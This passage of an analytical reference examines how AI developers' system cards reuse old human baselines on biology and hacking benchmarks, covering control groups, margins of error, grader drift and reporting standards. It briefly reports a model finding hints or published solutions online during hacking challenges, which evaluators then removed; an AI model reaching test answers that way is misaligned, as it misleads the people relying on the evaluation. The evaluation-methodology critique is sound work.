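In one variation of the test, models didn't learn how their work would be scored, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on the four tasks involved. The experts had done the ordinary version, with scores available, so the test's creators describe the 0.54 as a lower bound. Experts who also lacked the scores would probably have done worse, which would have raised the model's multiplier.

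Although the baseline is well documented, it will go out of date. The creators state that the multiplier depends on the tasks, the time limit, the Coder and the experts' skill. The experts' times reflect work done with Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's newest model when the paper came out. A better Coder might make fewer mistakes and let a person test more ideas in 40 hours. It might help experts more than models, or the reverse, and the 24 existing runs don't show which.

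A developer that runs a new model on TasteVal can use the published human baseline if it keeps Opus 4.8 as the Coder. If it switches to a newer Coder, it needs new human runs, which would cost about $219,000 for 24 people at the published average.

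## Baselines kept from earlier models

Developers rarely state how old a human score is. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with nineteen scientists on one biology test and twelve experts on another. It had published the scientists' score by January 2025 and the experts' score by August 2025, but a reader could easily assume that it tested both groups for Astra.

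A reader can date a baseline by working back from the developer's newest report through its earlier ones until the number disappears. The earliest report that contains it sets the latest possible date for the human test, because the developer may have tested people months before publishing. The reader can then go forwards again and record every change in how the developer describes the people, the statistic and the test.

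The figure 30.8% appears in two of OpenAI's cards with different meanings, so it helps to search for the name of the test as well as the number. In the August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI lists it as the experts' average on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. In the Astra card, it is the score of the virologist at the 78th percentile on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

### OpenAI's nineteen scientists

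OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* had already reported the nineteen scientists' consensus score (54%) and median (42%) on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA in January 2025, describing the work as "new expert baselining". Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) repeated the same sentence, including the word "new". The number of people and both scores were identical, so this was surely the same group. The word "new" is therefore weak evidence that a developer tested people for the model being reported. The baseline may also be older than January, since OpenAI compares o3-mini with o1 and o1-preview on this test, so the cards for those models are worth checking too.

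| OpenAI card | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 19 scientists, "new"; consensus 54%, median 42% | Consensus 80%, 80th percentile 63%; no participant details |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Same, still "new" | Same |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Same, without "new" | Same |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Same | Same |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Same | Same |
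| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 19 scientists; text gives only the consensus | Text gives only the consensus |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 19 scientists; 54%, now labelled the 80th percentile | Consensus 80%, with a short explanation of the term |

Astra scored 41.36%, well below the 54% threshold but close to the median scientist's 42%, which is missing from its card but appears in the older ones. If the test still has 108 questions, Astra trails the median scientist by less than one question, so it did about as well as a typical member of the group.

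The change of label on the ProtocolQA baseline is also suspicious. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI gave both a consensus score and an 80th percentile, 17 points apart, so it wasn't using the two terms as synonyms. One of the ProtocolQA labels is probably wrong, although the scientists' consensus score and 80th percentile could have coincided. A consensus is hard to define for short written answers, so the percentile label is somewhat more plausible.

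In the April 2025 card, only one version of o3 beat the median scientist, scoring 43%. Three months later, in the card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave that version a lower score, which it attributed to "further decontamination efforts". The scientists' score was unchanged, and all the models OpenAI plotted were below the median.

### Tacit knowledge, protocols and virology

OpenAI does not describe the people behind its tacit knowledge baseline in any of the seven cards. After August 2025, it also stopped reporting the baseline's 80th percentile, which was 63%. That figure would have helped readers interpret Astra's raw score of 63.33%. Without any adjustment for refusals, Astra is level with a strong individual expert but far below the consensus score of 80%.

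OpenAI kept the expert consensus baseline at 80% but changed the model scores it compared with that baseline. In August 2025, none of the models it tested scored above 80%. In March 2026, it reported each score with and without the refusal adjustment that it also used for Astra. GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking all scored above the baseline with the adjustment and below it without the adjustment.

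TroubleshootingBench has the most stable baseline. Its twelve experts first appear in the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI also explains that scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each. The description of the experts is the same in March 2026, and their 80th percentile of 36.4% is still the threshold for Astra. By then the score was at least a year old.

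The o3-mini card also calls the average human score on VCT "the SecureBio baseline", so the unexplained 40% average probably came from SecureBio rather than from a test that OpenAI ran. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI replaced it with 22.1% when it moved to the harder multiple-response format, and told readers about the change. It called the new figure a median, though the Astra card describes it as a mean.

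The two early-2025 cards also include the 38.4% baseline for BioLP-Bench. OpenAI calls it an expert baseline, but the test's creator has said that the participants were graduate students. The mistaken label appeared at least six months before xAI used it for Grok 4.

### Anthropic's thresholds and control groups

Anthropic's borrowed baselines are harder to date. The clearest case is VCT, for which Anthropic gave a human score in both its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. The later score is SecureBio's, so Anthropic probably reused a third-party number across models.

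The origin of Anthropic's other benchmark thresholds is unconfirmed. Reed and colleagues list the outside groups that supplied tests for Opus 4: FutureHouse, SecureBio, Deloitte and Faculty.ai. One of those tests is a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons with no published example. To confirm that its threshold comes from people, a reader would need to find a human score, a date and a group of participants in Anthropic's own reports. If the threshold is a round number with no participants reported, it is probably a judgement. A threshold can also change without anyone noticing, and none of the three developers in the audit gave concrete conditions under which it would abandon its conclusions about a model.

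It is also unconfirmed whether Anthropic recruited a new control group for each of its uplift trials. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study among earlier hands-on laboratory trials that were very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both. Averages from groups that small are noisy, so it matters whether Anthropic used the same group twice.

A reader can usually tell whether a developer reused a control group by comparing the group's results in the two reports. For example, if both reports give ten people, an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the developer almost certainly reused the group, since two separate groups would be very unlikely to match on all three figures. A different average with a new testing date points to a new group. If a report gives only the ratio between the treatment and control groups' scores, the reader can't tell.

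Reusing a control group also means that the comparison is no longer randomised. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the two groups should differ in little else. A control group from an earlier year also differs in when and how the developer recruited it, and perhaps in who scored the work. In the same invented case, people with the new model average 56%, twice the old control group's 28%. If a control group tested today would reach 35%, the real ratio is 1.6. A developer that treats a doubling as its warning sign would find one using the old control group but not using the new one.

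### What changes around a fixed number

A human baseline kept from an earlier model can mislead if the questions have changed. For the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking challenges, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. OpenAI warned that the scores weren't comparable with earlier cards and ran o3 and o4-mini again on the new challenges. Retesting people would have cost more. If OpenAI had kept a human score of 60% from the old set, a model that matched those people could have dropped to around 40% and looked much weaker than them. METR's change of task suite shifted some time horizons by a similar amount.

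Comparing question counts is a quick first check on a reused baseline, but the comparison should cover the questions the baseline was measured on. OpenAI lists 3,668 questions in WMDP, while the paper that introduced the test lists 4,157. Both list 1,520 biology questions, so the difference in totals is no reason to reject a human score on that part.

The grader can change too, which matters most for written answers. Suppose a scientist gets half of an open-ended test right. If a grader accepts 80% of right answers and wrongly accepts 5% of wrong ones, the scientist scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%. A second grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would give the same answers 52.5%. If the developer keeps the human score from the first grader and uses the second for its new model, a model that also gets half the test right appears to be ten points better than the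 scientist.

A developer can easily solve this problem by keeping what people wrote. For o3-mini, OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers with human answers saved from its evaluations of GPT-4o. Each human answer was drawn at random from the three best written by experts with internet access. The human answers were old, but the same new judges assessed both sets. OpenAI also told readers where the human answers came from and that they were among the best, so it was more open about reusing this baseline than any other in its cards discussed here.

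A model may also gain tools that people did not have. The version of deep research with web access solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges within 12 attempts, compared with 47% for the version without. After OpenAI removed attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the success rate of single attempts fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the difference from the version without web access was within the margin of error. First-solve times come from teams in live competitions, who usually have no published solutions to find. For GPT-5's ProtocolQA test, OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a program to flag cheating and checked the flagged attempts by hand.

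Blocking websites doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. OpenAI argued that leaked discussions had little effect on deep research's ProtocolQA score, because the model scored 28% with browsing and 27% without. That comparison only detects answers the model looked up during the test, since answers learned in training would have raised both scores equally. ProtocolQA is published, so the risk that its answers are in the training data grows with each new model, while the scientists' score stays the same. The tacit knowledge questions are unpublished, so this risk is much lower for them.

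Finally, people can do more with ordinary software now than when they set the baseline. An expert "with internet access" in 2024 may have used a search engine that returned a list of links. The same expert now gets an answer written by a language model at the top of the page. A baseline set before this change is lower than the one experts would set today.

Harder questions, a stricter grader and more refusals matter most when a developer uses an old baseline to rule out a danger, because they make the new model look weaker than it is.

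### A control group from summer 2025

The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues has one of the best documented control groups in this field, so it is a good test of whether such a group could be reused as a baseline for a later model. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work without guidance on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

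Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues made a pooled estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

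A developer testing a 2026 model could recruit only a group with AI and compare its results with the 6.6% from Hong and colleagues' study. In some respects this is reasonable. Hong and colleagues describe the recruitment, training, laboratory and rules in detail. They measured success with methods such as cell counting and DNA sequencing, so a later team could score its own participants in nearly the same way. That team would have to use the final criteria, because Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the study, before they knew who was in which group.

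The 2025 control rate is imprecise, because five successes in 76 people give a 95% range for the true rate of about 3% to about 14%. Suppose 12 of 77 people (15.6%) succeed with the 2026 model, more than twice the control rate. Under the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large with a probability of about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. A thirteenth success would lower that probability to 0.04. The developer's conclusion would depend on one person's result, and on the assumption that its recruits were no better than the 2025 ones.

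Any chance error in a reused control group also affects every later comparison. If the 76 people were unusually weak, every model compared with them will seem to help more than it does.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the control group on the network and on each device, including the AI summaries in search engines, and let participants read forums but not post. Four of the 76 still reported occasional use of AI. The group therefore shows what novices could do in 2025 with the internet and almost no AI. Comparing this group with novices who use a 2026 model can show how much the model adds to a world without AI, but not how much it adds to what novices already have, which now includes other capable models.

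For that second question, the trial's 77 participants who had AI might be a better comparison. They used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters, and 5.2% completed the core tasks. But the set of models changed during the trial, as GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to look at. Novices a year later may be more skilled with these tools, and a developer that compared them with the 2025 group would attribute some of the effect of that skill to the new model.

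Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for frontier models, or for models combined with better software. Reusing the control group would be defensible as a rough first look, but it would not support a claim that a new model gives novices no meaningful help.

### When to keep an old baseline

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to reuse a baseline. Collecting a new one can be expensive. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended 37 sessions on average, so the control group alone took about 11,000 paid hours. Suitable experts are also scarce, and showing an unpublished test to each new group creates another chance for the questions to leak.

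Testing a new group can also obscure progress. On open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 23% and Astra scored 41%, and readers can compare both with the same nineteen scientists. If OpenAI had tested a different group for each model, the human score would have varied with the recruits. OpenAI could also have chosen a higher baseline each time a model came close to the old one. An error in a fixed baseline largely cancels out when a reader compares two models. If 10% of novices succeed with one model and 20% with the next, the second group did twice as well, whatever the control group scored.

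An old baseline is also better than a guess. Before their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group, novices working without AI, would complete the core tasks, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0%. Only 6.6% did. Compared with the assumed 18.8%, the AI group's 5.2% would have made it look as if AI seriously hurt performance. On cell culture, the control group did much better than expected.

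Reuse is sound when these conditions hold:

- The questions and answer format are the same, or the developer has each person's result on each question. With those results, it can drop the questions that have changed or leaked and recalculate the human score on the rest.
- The same grader, working to the same rules, scores both sides. For written answers, this means grading the old human answers again.
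- The tools people had still suit the question. Experts without AI are the right comparison for what a model can do alone, but perhaps the wrong one for what it adds to today's tools.
- The gap between the model and the people is clearly larger than the baseline's margin of error.
- For an uplift trial, the new participants resemble the old ones and do the same tasks under the same rules, and the developer tells readers that chance did not assign people to the two groups.

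A developer that isn't sure whether an old baseline still holds can give the same test to a few new people. If the median score on ProtocolQA had risen from 42% to about 70%, for instance because people now have better software, five scientists would be enough to detect the change, but they would not be enough to detect a rise to 45%.

The ProtocolQA baseline in the Astra card meets some of these conditions. OpenAI has described the same 19 people since January 2025 and used the same 108 questions at least until March 2026. But the test is public, the cards do not say who graded the scientists' answers, and the 54% threshold is roughly the fourth- or fifth-best score of the 19. Astra's 41% is close enough to the scientists' median that a new group's median could fall above or below it. OpenAI can reasonably keep the old baseline to show how much its models have improved, but it needs to test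 new scientists to argue that Astra is weaker than experts.

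## What can be concluded when details are missing

After tracing a baseline and checking its fit, a reader may still have only a single human score, with no number of participants, margin of error or test conditions. Some claims that rest on such a score hold up anyway. Three steps help to find out which:

1. Estimate the margin of error of the model's score from the number of questions.
2. Work out how wrong the human score would have to be to reverse the claim.
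3. Ask which direction of error would undermine the decision that the claim supports.

Most of the examples here come from xAI's April 2026 card for Grok 4.20, which sets human and model scores side by side but gives no question counts or intervals.

### The model's margin of error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so a model's score would change somewhat with other questions of the same kind. When answers are simply right or wrong, the usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error:

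standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

On CloningScenarios, a genetic cloning test, Grok 4.20 scored 67% and the human baseline is 60%. The model's confidence interval would be about 50% to 84% if the test had 30 questions and 58% to 76% if it had 100, and the human score lies inside both ranges. Even if the human score were exact, the test would need about 175 questions for a seven-point lead to exceed the margin of error.

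xAI doesn't state the number, but a reader can make a good guess. The documentation page *LAB-Bench*, for the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, lists 33 CloningScenarios questions. Getting 22 of 33 right gives 67%, and getting 15 right gives 45%, which is the score that xAI reports for the older Grok 4. No other test length between 25 and 39 questions can produce both scores in a single run. This isn't proof, because xAI may have averaged several runs, but 33 is the most likely number. The interval is then 51% to 83%.

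The simple formula is less reliable for short tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many ways of calculating intervals and recommends the Wilson score interval for right-or-wrong results on 15 to 100 questions:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 22 right answers out of 33, the Wilson interval is 50% to 80%. It sits closer to one half than the simple interval, because a high score on a few questions is likely to include some luck. Arawjo advises against bootstrapping (estimating the margin by repeatedly resampling the results) with fewer than 100 questions. In the simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

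Either formula can also make the interval too narrow when the questions aren't independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors on two popular tests could be more than three times as large when the calculation allowed for groups of related questions. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, asks three questions about each of 52 protocols. If a model scores 40% and all 156 questions are independent, its margin is about 8 points either way. If the model always gets the three questions about a protocol all right or all wrong, the test has only 52 independent results, and the margin is about 13 points.

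Repeated runs can mislead in a similar way. Ten runs of the same 33 cloning questions produce 330 answers, and treating them as 330 separate questions would give an interval of 62% to 72%, which seems to put Grok 4.20 safely above the human baseline. The extra runs reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't add any questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, notes that the same model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. This randomness may account for part of the unexplained fall in Grok 4's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 60% in xAI's 2025 cards to 55% in this one.

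The interval also leaves out grading errors, which matter when an AI system grades written answers. Arawjo found that statistical tests run directly on the AI's scores can show differences that don't exist, even when the AI agrees closely with human graders. CloningScenarios is multiple-choice, so it doesn't have this problem.

### CloningScenarios: a claim that its own table contradicts

Below the table in its Grok 4.20 card, xAI writes that the model "performs worse than human baselines" on tests such as FigQA and CloningScenarios. But in the table, the model is seven points ahead on CloningScenarios. The sentence would have been true of Grok 4, which was 15 points behind, and the wording closely follows xAI's previous card, so the company probably forgot to update it. The table could also be wrong, and nothing else in the card settles which one is.

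Correcting the sentence to "better than humans" wouldn't make it secure. The model's interval extends to ten points below the human score, and the human score has a margin of its own, which xAI doesn't report. If the human standard error were 5 points, the standard error of the difference would be

√(8.2² + 5²) = 9.6 points

The lead would then be 7 points, give or take 19, so the model could be anywhere from 12 points behind to 26 ahead.

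The order would reverse if the human score were just over seven points too low. FutureHouse warned that the baseline may be too low for trained molecular biologists. According to the Institute's documentation, each question would probably take such a biologist more than ten minutes, so the 33 public questions alone would take at least five and a half hours of concentrated work.

The baseline could also be too high if the 60% counts only the questions that FutureHouse's evaluators attempted and those were the easier ones. A reader can't tell which effect is larger, so even the direction of the error is unknown.

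Other publications don't resolve this. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the successor to LAB-Bench, states that models have surpassed human level on CloningScenarios. It cites other reports for this claim and repeats that the human evaluation has caveats. The claim fits xAI's table better than xAI's text, but it isn't based on a new test of people, so it doesn't make the 60% more reliable.

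The successor's own cloning test will be even harder to interpret on this point because it has only 14 tasks. A model that solved seven of them would have a Wilson interval of 27% to 73%. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### FigQA and ProtocolQA

The other half of xAI's sentence is better supported. On FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures, Grok 4.20 scored 66% against a human score of 77%. If xAI used the 181 public questions, the model's interval is 59% to 73%, entirely below the human score. The human score would have to be 11 points too high for the model to match it, and xAI says its human baselines are probably too low. The claim still depends on how many people took the test, because the gap is no longer clearly larger than chance if the human standard error is above about 4 points.

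xAI also writes that the model matches or outperforms the human baselines on protocol troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA both scored 79%, and with 108 questions the model's interval is 71% to 87%. The data are therefore consistent with a model that is several points better or worse than the people. "Matches" is a fair description of the two scores, but equal scores on 108 questions don't establish equal ability.

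### VCT: a large gap and an unknown format

Grok 4.20 scored 54% on VCT, compared with a human baseline of 22%. xAI doesn't give the number of questions, but even with only 100, the model's 95% confidence interval would be 44% to 64%, and the low end is twice the human score. The human score would have to be about 2.5 times as high to match the model's.

Known differences between baselines indicate how large an error is plausible. Choosing a stronger expert makes some difference, but the virologist at the 78th percentile scored only 30.8%. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, the experts' consensus was 17 points above their 80th percentile. Errors of this size would easily reverse the order on CloningScenarios but leave Grok 4.20 well ahead on VCT.

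A difference in answer format is one of the few errors that could remove most of the gap, because format alone can double a score. The virologists' 22% comes from the multiple-response format, but xAI calls the test "multiple-choice" and doesn't say which format it gave Grok 4.20. If it used the easier single-select format, a reader can estimate the effect in two ways.

Using a single-select baseline could raise the human score. OpenAI once gave a 40% human baseline for VCT, apparently in that format, which would cut the model's lead from 32 points to 14. The hypothetical virologist from the earlier comparison of formats, who scores 22% on multiple-response questions, would score 46% on single-select ones. That would cut the lead to 8 points, and 46% lies within the model's interval for a 100-question test.

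The second approach is to lower the model's score. In the results Reed and colleagues compared, o3 scored 15 points lower in the harder format and o1 24 points lower. If Grok 4.20 lost as much as o1, it would score 30%, 8 points above the virologists. These estimates are rough because the change of format affects each model differently.

The model is ahead under both estimates, so it probably outscores the average virologist on these questions even if the two formats differ. The size of the lead is much less certain, and saying that the model scores two and a half times as high as virologists is justified only if the formats match.

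### Which direction of error matters

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a human score that is too low can lead a developer to overstate the risk. A score that is too high can be falsely reassuring. Whether an error weakens or strengthens a developer's claim depends on the claim.

| Claim | If the human score is too low | If the human score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| The model is above humans | The claim may be false, and the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need | The claim is stronger than it looks |
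| The model is below humans | The claim is stronger than it looks | The claim may be false, and the developer may leave out safeguards it needs |

Unnecessary filters block legitimate biologists, and people may stop listening to a developer that raises the alarm too often. But a developer can loosen a filter later, while it can't undo harm that a missing safeguard allowed. It is therefore reasonable to ask for better evidence about a baseline when a developer uses it to rule out a danger than when the developer uses it to justify caution.

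In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI responded to the results with filters on restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The high scores on VCT and the WMDP knowledge test are enough to support that decision even if their human baselines are somewhat too low, and the mistaken sentence about CloningScenarios doesn't change this. That sentence would be a serious problem if a report used the model's supposed weakness at cloning as a reason to release it without filters.

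xAI's caveat about underestimated experts also has a different meaning for each claim. It weakens the claim that the model outperforms people on VCT, though not by enough to reverse it. It strengthens the claim that the model is worse than people at reading figures, since specialists would probably be even further ahead. A developer that wants to reassure readers needs to address the opposite possibility, that its human score is too high.

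OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA, below the 54% threshold. If the test still has 108 questions, the interval around Astra's score is about 32% to 51%, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The threshold is the scientists' 80th percentile, though, and their median was 42%. The result therefore supports the claim that Astra scores below strong experts on this test, but not that it scores below typical ones.

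### Four verdicts

The three steps lead to one of four verdicts on a claim:

- **Supported:** the claim survives chance variation and any plausible error in the human score.
- **Supported with a stated caveat:** the claim holds if some unreported detail is as the reader assumes, and the reader names that detail.
- **Cannot be checked:** the missing details could easily reverse the claim, or there is no human score at all.
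- **Contradicted:** the published figures show the opposite.

The developer's claim that Grok 4.20 scored below the published baseline is wrong as written, though trained molecular biologists may well be better at cloning than the model.

| Claim | Model and human scores | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 is above the human baseline on WMDP biology | 91% and 61% | Supported | The human score would have to be 30 points higher |
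| Grok 4.20 is above virologists on VCT | 54% and 22% | Supported with a stated caveat | The formats may differ, so the size of the lead is unknown |
| Grok 4.20 is below the human baseline on FigQA | 66% and 77% | Supported with a stated caveat | Assumes 181 questions and a human standard error below about 4 points |
| Astra is below strong experts on ProtocolQA | 41% and 54% | Supported with a stated caveat | The median scientist scored about the same as Astra |
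| Grok 4.20 is below the human baseline on CloningScenarios | 67% and 60% | Contradicted | The model's score is higher |
| Grok 4.20 is better at cloning than trained molecular biologists | 67% and 60% | Cannot be checked | The lead is within the margin of error, and the baseline may be wrong in either direction |
| Grok 4 is below a human professional at whole cyberattacks | None published | Cannot be checked | xAI names neither the tester nor the professional |

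A claim that cannot be checked may still be true. xAI's unnamed tester may have carefully compared Grok 4 with skilled professionals, and the company may have good reasons for withholding some details. But the claim supported a decision to add no extra filters for hacking, so an outside reader shouldn't count it as evidence that the model was safe with respect to hacking.

The verdicts also change with new details. If xAI confirmed that Grok 4.20 took VCT in the multiple-response format, the claim about virologists would move to "supported". For cloning, a new baseline from molecular biologists who answered every question would help, but with only 33 questions, a seven-point gap would still be too small to show whether the model or the biologists did better.

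## What a report should say about a baseline it did not make

Most of the details missing from the earlier examples would fit in a paragraph. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, has three criteria for what that paragraph should contain. A partial pass earns half a point and a full pass earns one.

| Criterion | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
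|---|---|---|
| Participants and recruitment | Number of people. For experts, their field and either their education or their relevant experience. For others, what kind of people they were and what they knew | How the testers recruited them, and anything about recruitment likely to bias the sample |
| Performance statistics and differences from the AI test | A suitable summary statistic | Margin of error, with its confidence level. A reason for the statistic if it is neither the mean nor the one used for the model. Any important difference between the two tests |
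| Testing conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time people actually spent, and any problems on the day, such as poor motivation |

A report gets the half point only if it has everything in the minimum column. A developer that states how long the experts had but not whether they could use the internet earns nothing for testing conditions. In its Grok 4 card, xAI described BioLP-Bench's human score of 38.4% only as "human expert", which would earn half a point out of three.

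McCaslin and colleagues use an invented group of fifteen experts to show what full credit looks like. The sample text lists their doctorates by field and notes that thirteen were based in the United States. They had eight hours and could use the internet but not AI tools. They were paid $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and fourteen rated their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. The microbiologists averaged 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery, so a reader can see a gap between specialists and the rest that the overall average of 62% doesn't show.

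The minimum level leaves out two details that often decide whether a comparison holds. One is the human margin of error, which a reader needs to tell whether Grok 4.20's shortfall on reading scientific figures is larger than chance would explain. The other is the list of differences between the two tests, which a developer has to give only "where applicable". McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored a "where applicable" item. If a report lists no differences, there may have been none, or nobody may have checked.

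For borrowed baselines, the larger gap is that none of the three criteria covers who ran the human test or when. OpenAI could have earned full marks for the nineteen scientists in its GPT-6 Astra card without telling readers that their score was at least 20 months old. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer can get three points for a badly run human test by describing it in full.

### Whether a citation is enough

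STREAM requires a model report to include the details of a human baseline "even if the baselining was done externally or was detailed elsewhere". A developer that only cites a benchmark's paper fails the criteria, even if that paper contains a complete account of the human test. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that important information doesn't get lost between documents.

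A reasonable objection to this rule is that it would add too much text to model reports, which are already long. The three sample passages for the invented experts come to more than 300 words, so a report with ten benchmarks would need over 3,000 words about people who took tests, much of it copied from published papers. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared public record of AI test results, makes a similar objection to checklists in general. It argues that they are tiring to fill in and make several teams do the same work, and that developers have historically not widely adopted this kind of documentation.

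The description is easy to shorten. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they supply a fill-in template. If the same group of scientists took two tests, one description can cover both. If a report leaves the details out, each reader has to find them separately. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and the policy specialists stressed that people in their field have little time to piece together technical details from several places.

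Sometimes the details of a baseline are already public, and a developer could also give that as a reason for leaving them out. But summarising them then takes little effort, as Reed and colleagues point out. Their examples are the number of questions and the experts' scores, which a paper usually states prominently. How many hours people had, or how testers recruited them, may be harder to find or missing. The paper that xAI cited for the WMDP test had no human scores.

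Even a thorough paper can't describe how its human test differed from the developer's test of a model, because the paper usually predates the model. Only the developer knows whether it left out the questions with images, switched to single-select answers or let the model search the web. A citation can therefore satisfy part of the first and third criteria, but not the second.

Copying facts from the original paper into a report can introduce errors. OpenAI called the virologists' 22.1% a median in one card and a mean in another, and a reader needs the original paper to settle which is right. The best practice is therefore to state the essential facts in the report and cite the page or table they came from. The longer account of recruitment and scoring can stay in the paper.

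Some details may be too sensitive to publish, but the baseline criteria don't ask for the kind McCaslin and colleagues mean, such as how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon. The participants' privacy is a better reason for caution, because a description such as "a virologist with military experience in biological threat assessment" may fit very few people. A developer can protect their privacy by describing the group as a whole.

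STREAM allows third-party attestation for details that a developer has to withhold. The developer states in the report that it has shared the information with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body publicly confirms the relevant point. Reed and colleagues followed this rule in their audit, counting an element as met if a developer withheld it for security reasons and supplied an attestation.

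An attestation is more useful when it states what was checked and what was found. If an institute confirms only that a developer's expert baseline is "sound", readers can't calculate a margin of error or judge whether the experts resemble the people in the threat being considered. It would be far more useful for the institute to say that it saw the results of eight virologists, recalculated their average as 61%, and found that they were given the same questions as the model. Saying this would reveal nothing dangerous.

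The attesting body has to be independent of the baseline as well as of the developer. SecureBio, for example, assesses models before release under principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published reports on those assessments independently of the developers. It could credibly attest to many things in a model report, but it produced the virologists' score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), so someone else would need to check that number.

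A developer may not have the details of a human baseline that a contractor ran. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts of the report they know best, which works if the developer asks for this before the work starts. The contract can require the contractor to hand over the number of participants, their qualifications, the conditions, and each person's score as well as the average. If the developer didn't ask for these details, its report can still say that it doesn't have them.

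### A provenance note

A short note in a fixed format would cover the STREAM criteria and add the missing facts about origin and date. In the invented case from the start of this reference, a model scored 55% on 50 laboratory questions, and the developer reported only "expert baseline: 61%" for eight virologists whom a contractor had tested. If the eight scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the developer could have written:

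> The human baseline is 61%, the mean score of eight virologists (95% interval 54% to 68%). A contractor recruited them from its own network and tested them in March 2026. All hold doctorates. Each answered the same 50 questions as the model, in the same format, with web search but no AI tools, and had up to six hours. They were paid a flat fee. We know of no differences between their test and the model's. This report is the first to use the baseline, which comes from the contractor's unpublished report.

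This takes fewer than 80 words, meets the minimum for all three criteria, and includes most of the further details. It also changes the conclusion. The model's 55% is inside the experts' interval, so the developer can't confidently claim that the model is weaker than virologists.

The table below lists each line of the note and fills it in for the BioLP-Bench score in xAI's Grok 4 card. "Unknown" means that the answer could not be determined from the card or from the public comment by the test's creator, Igor Ivanov. The preprint that introduced the test might contain the answer, or Ivanov might know it.

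| Line of the note | What to write | BioLP-Bench, as used for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Figure, type of statistic, margin of error | 38.4%; statistic and margin unknown |
| Source | Document and page with the human score | Unknown; xAI cites the 2024 preprint for the test only |
| Tester and date | Who tested the people, and when | Ivanov, by his own account; no later than January 2025, when OpenAI published the score |
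| Participants | Number, field, qualifications, recruitment | Graduate students, according to Ivanov; number, field and recruitment unknown |
| Items | Version of the test, number of questions, how many each person answered | Unknown |
| Conditions | Time, tools, rule on AI help, pay | Unknown |
| Differences from the model's test | A list, or "none known" | Unknown; the web version of Grok 4 may have been able to search |
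| Earlier uses | Previous reports with the same score, and any changes since | OpenAI's cards for o3-mini and deep research |

xAI could have filled most of the empty lines by writing to Ivanov, and only xAI can fill in the line about differences. Even without his help, it could have told readers that the people were graduate students, that it didn't know how many took part or what they could look up, and that experienced scientists might score higher.

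STREAM gives a developer little reason to be this candid. Its minimum requirement for describing participants includes their number, so a note that lists the number as unknown scores zero, just like a report that doesn't mention the participants. A future version could give some credit to a developer that says it looked for a detail and couldn't find it. Readers would then know they needn't repeat the search, and other developers would know that the baseline needs replacing.

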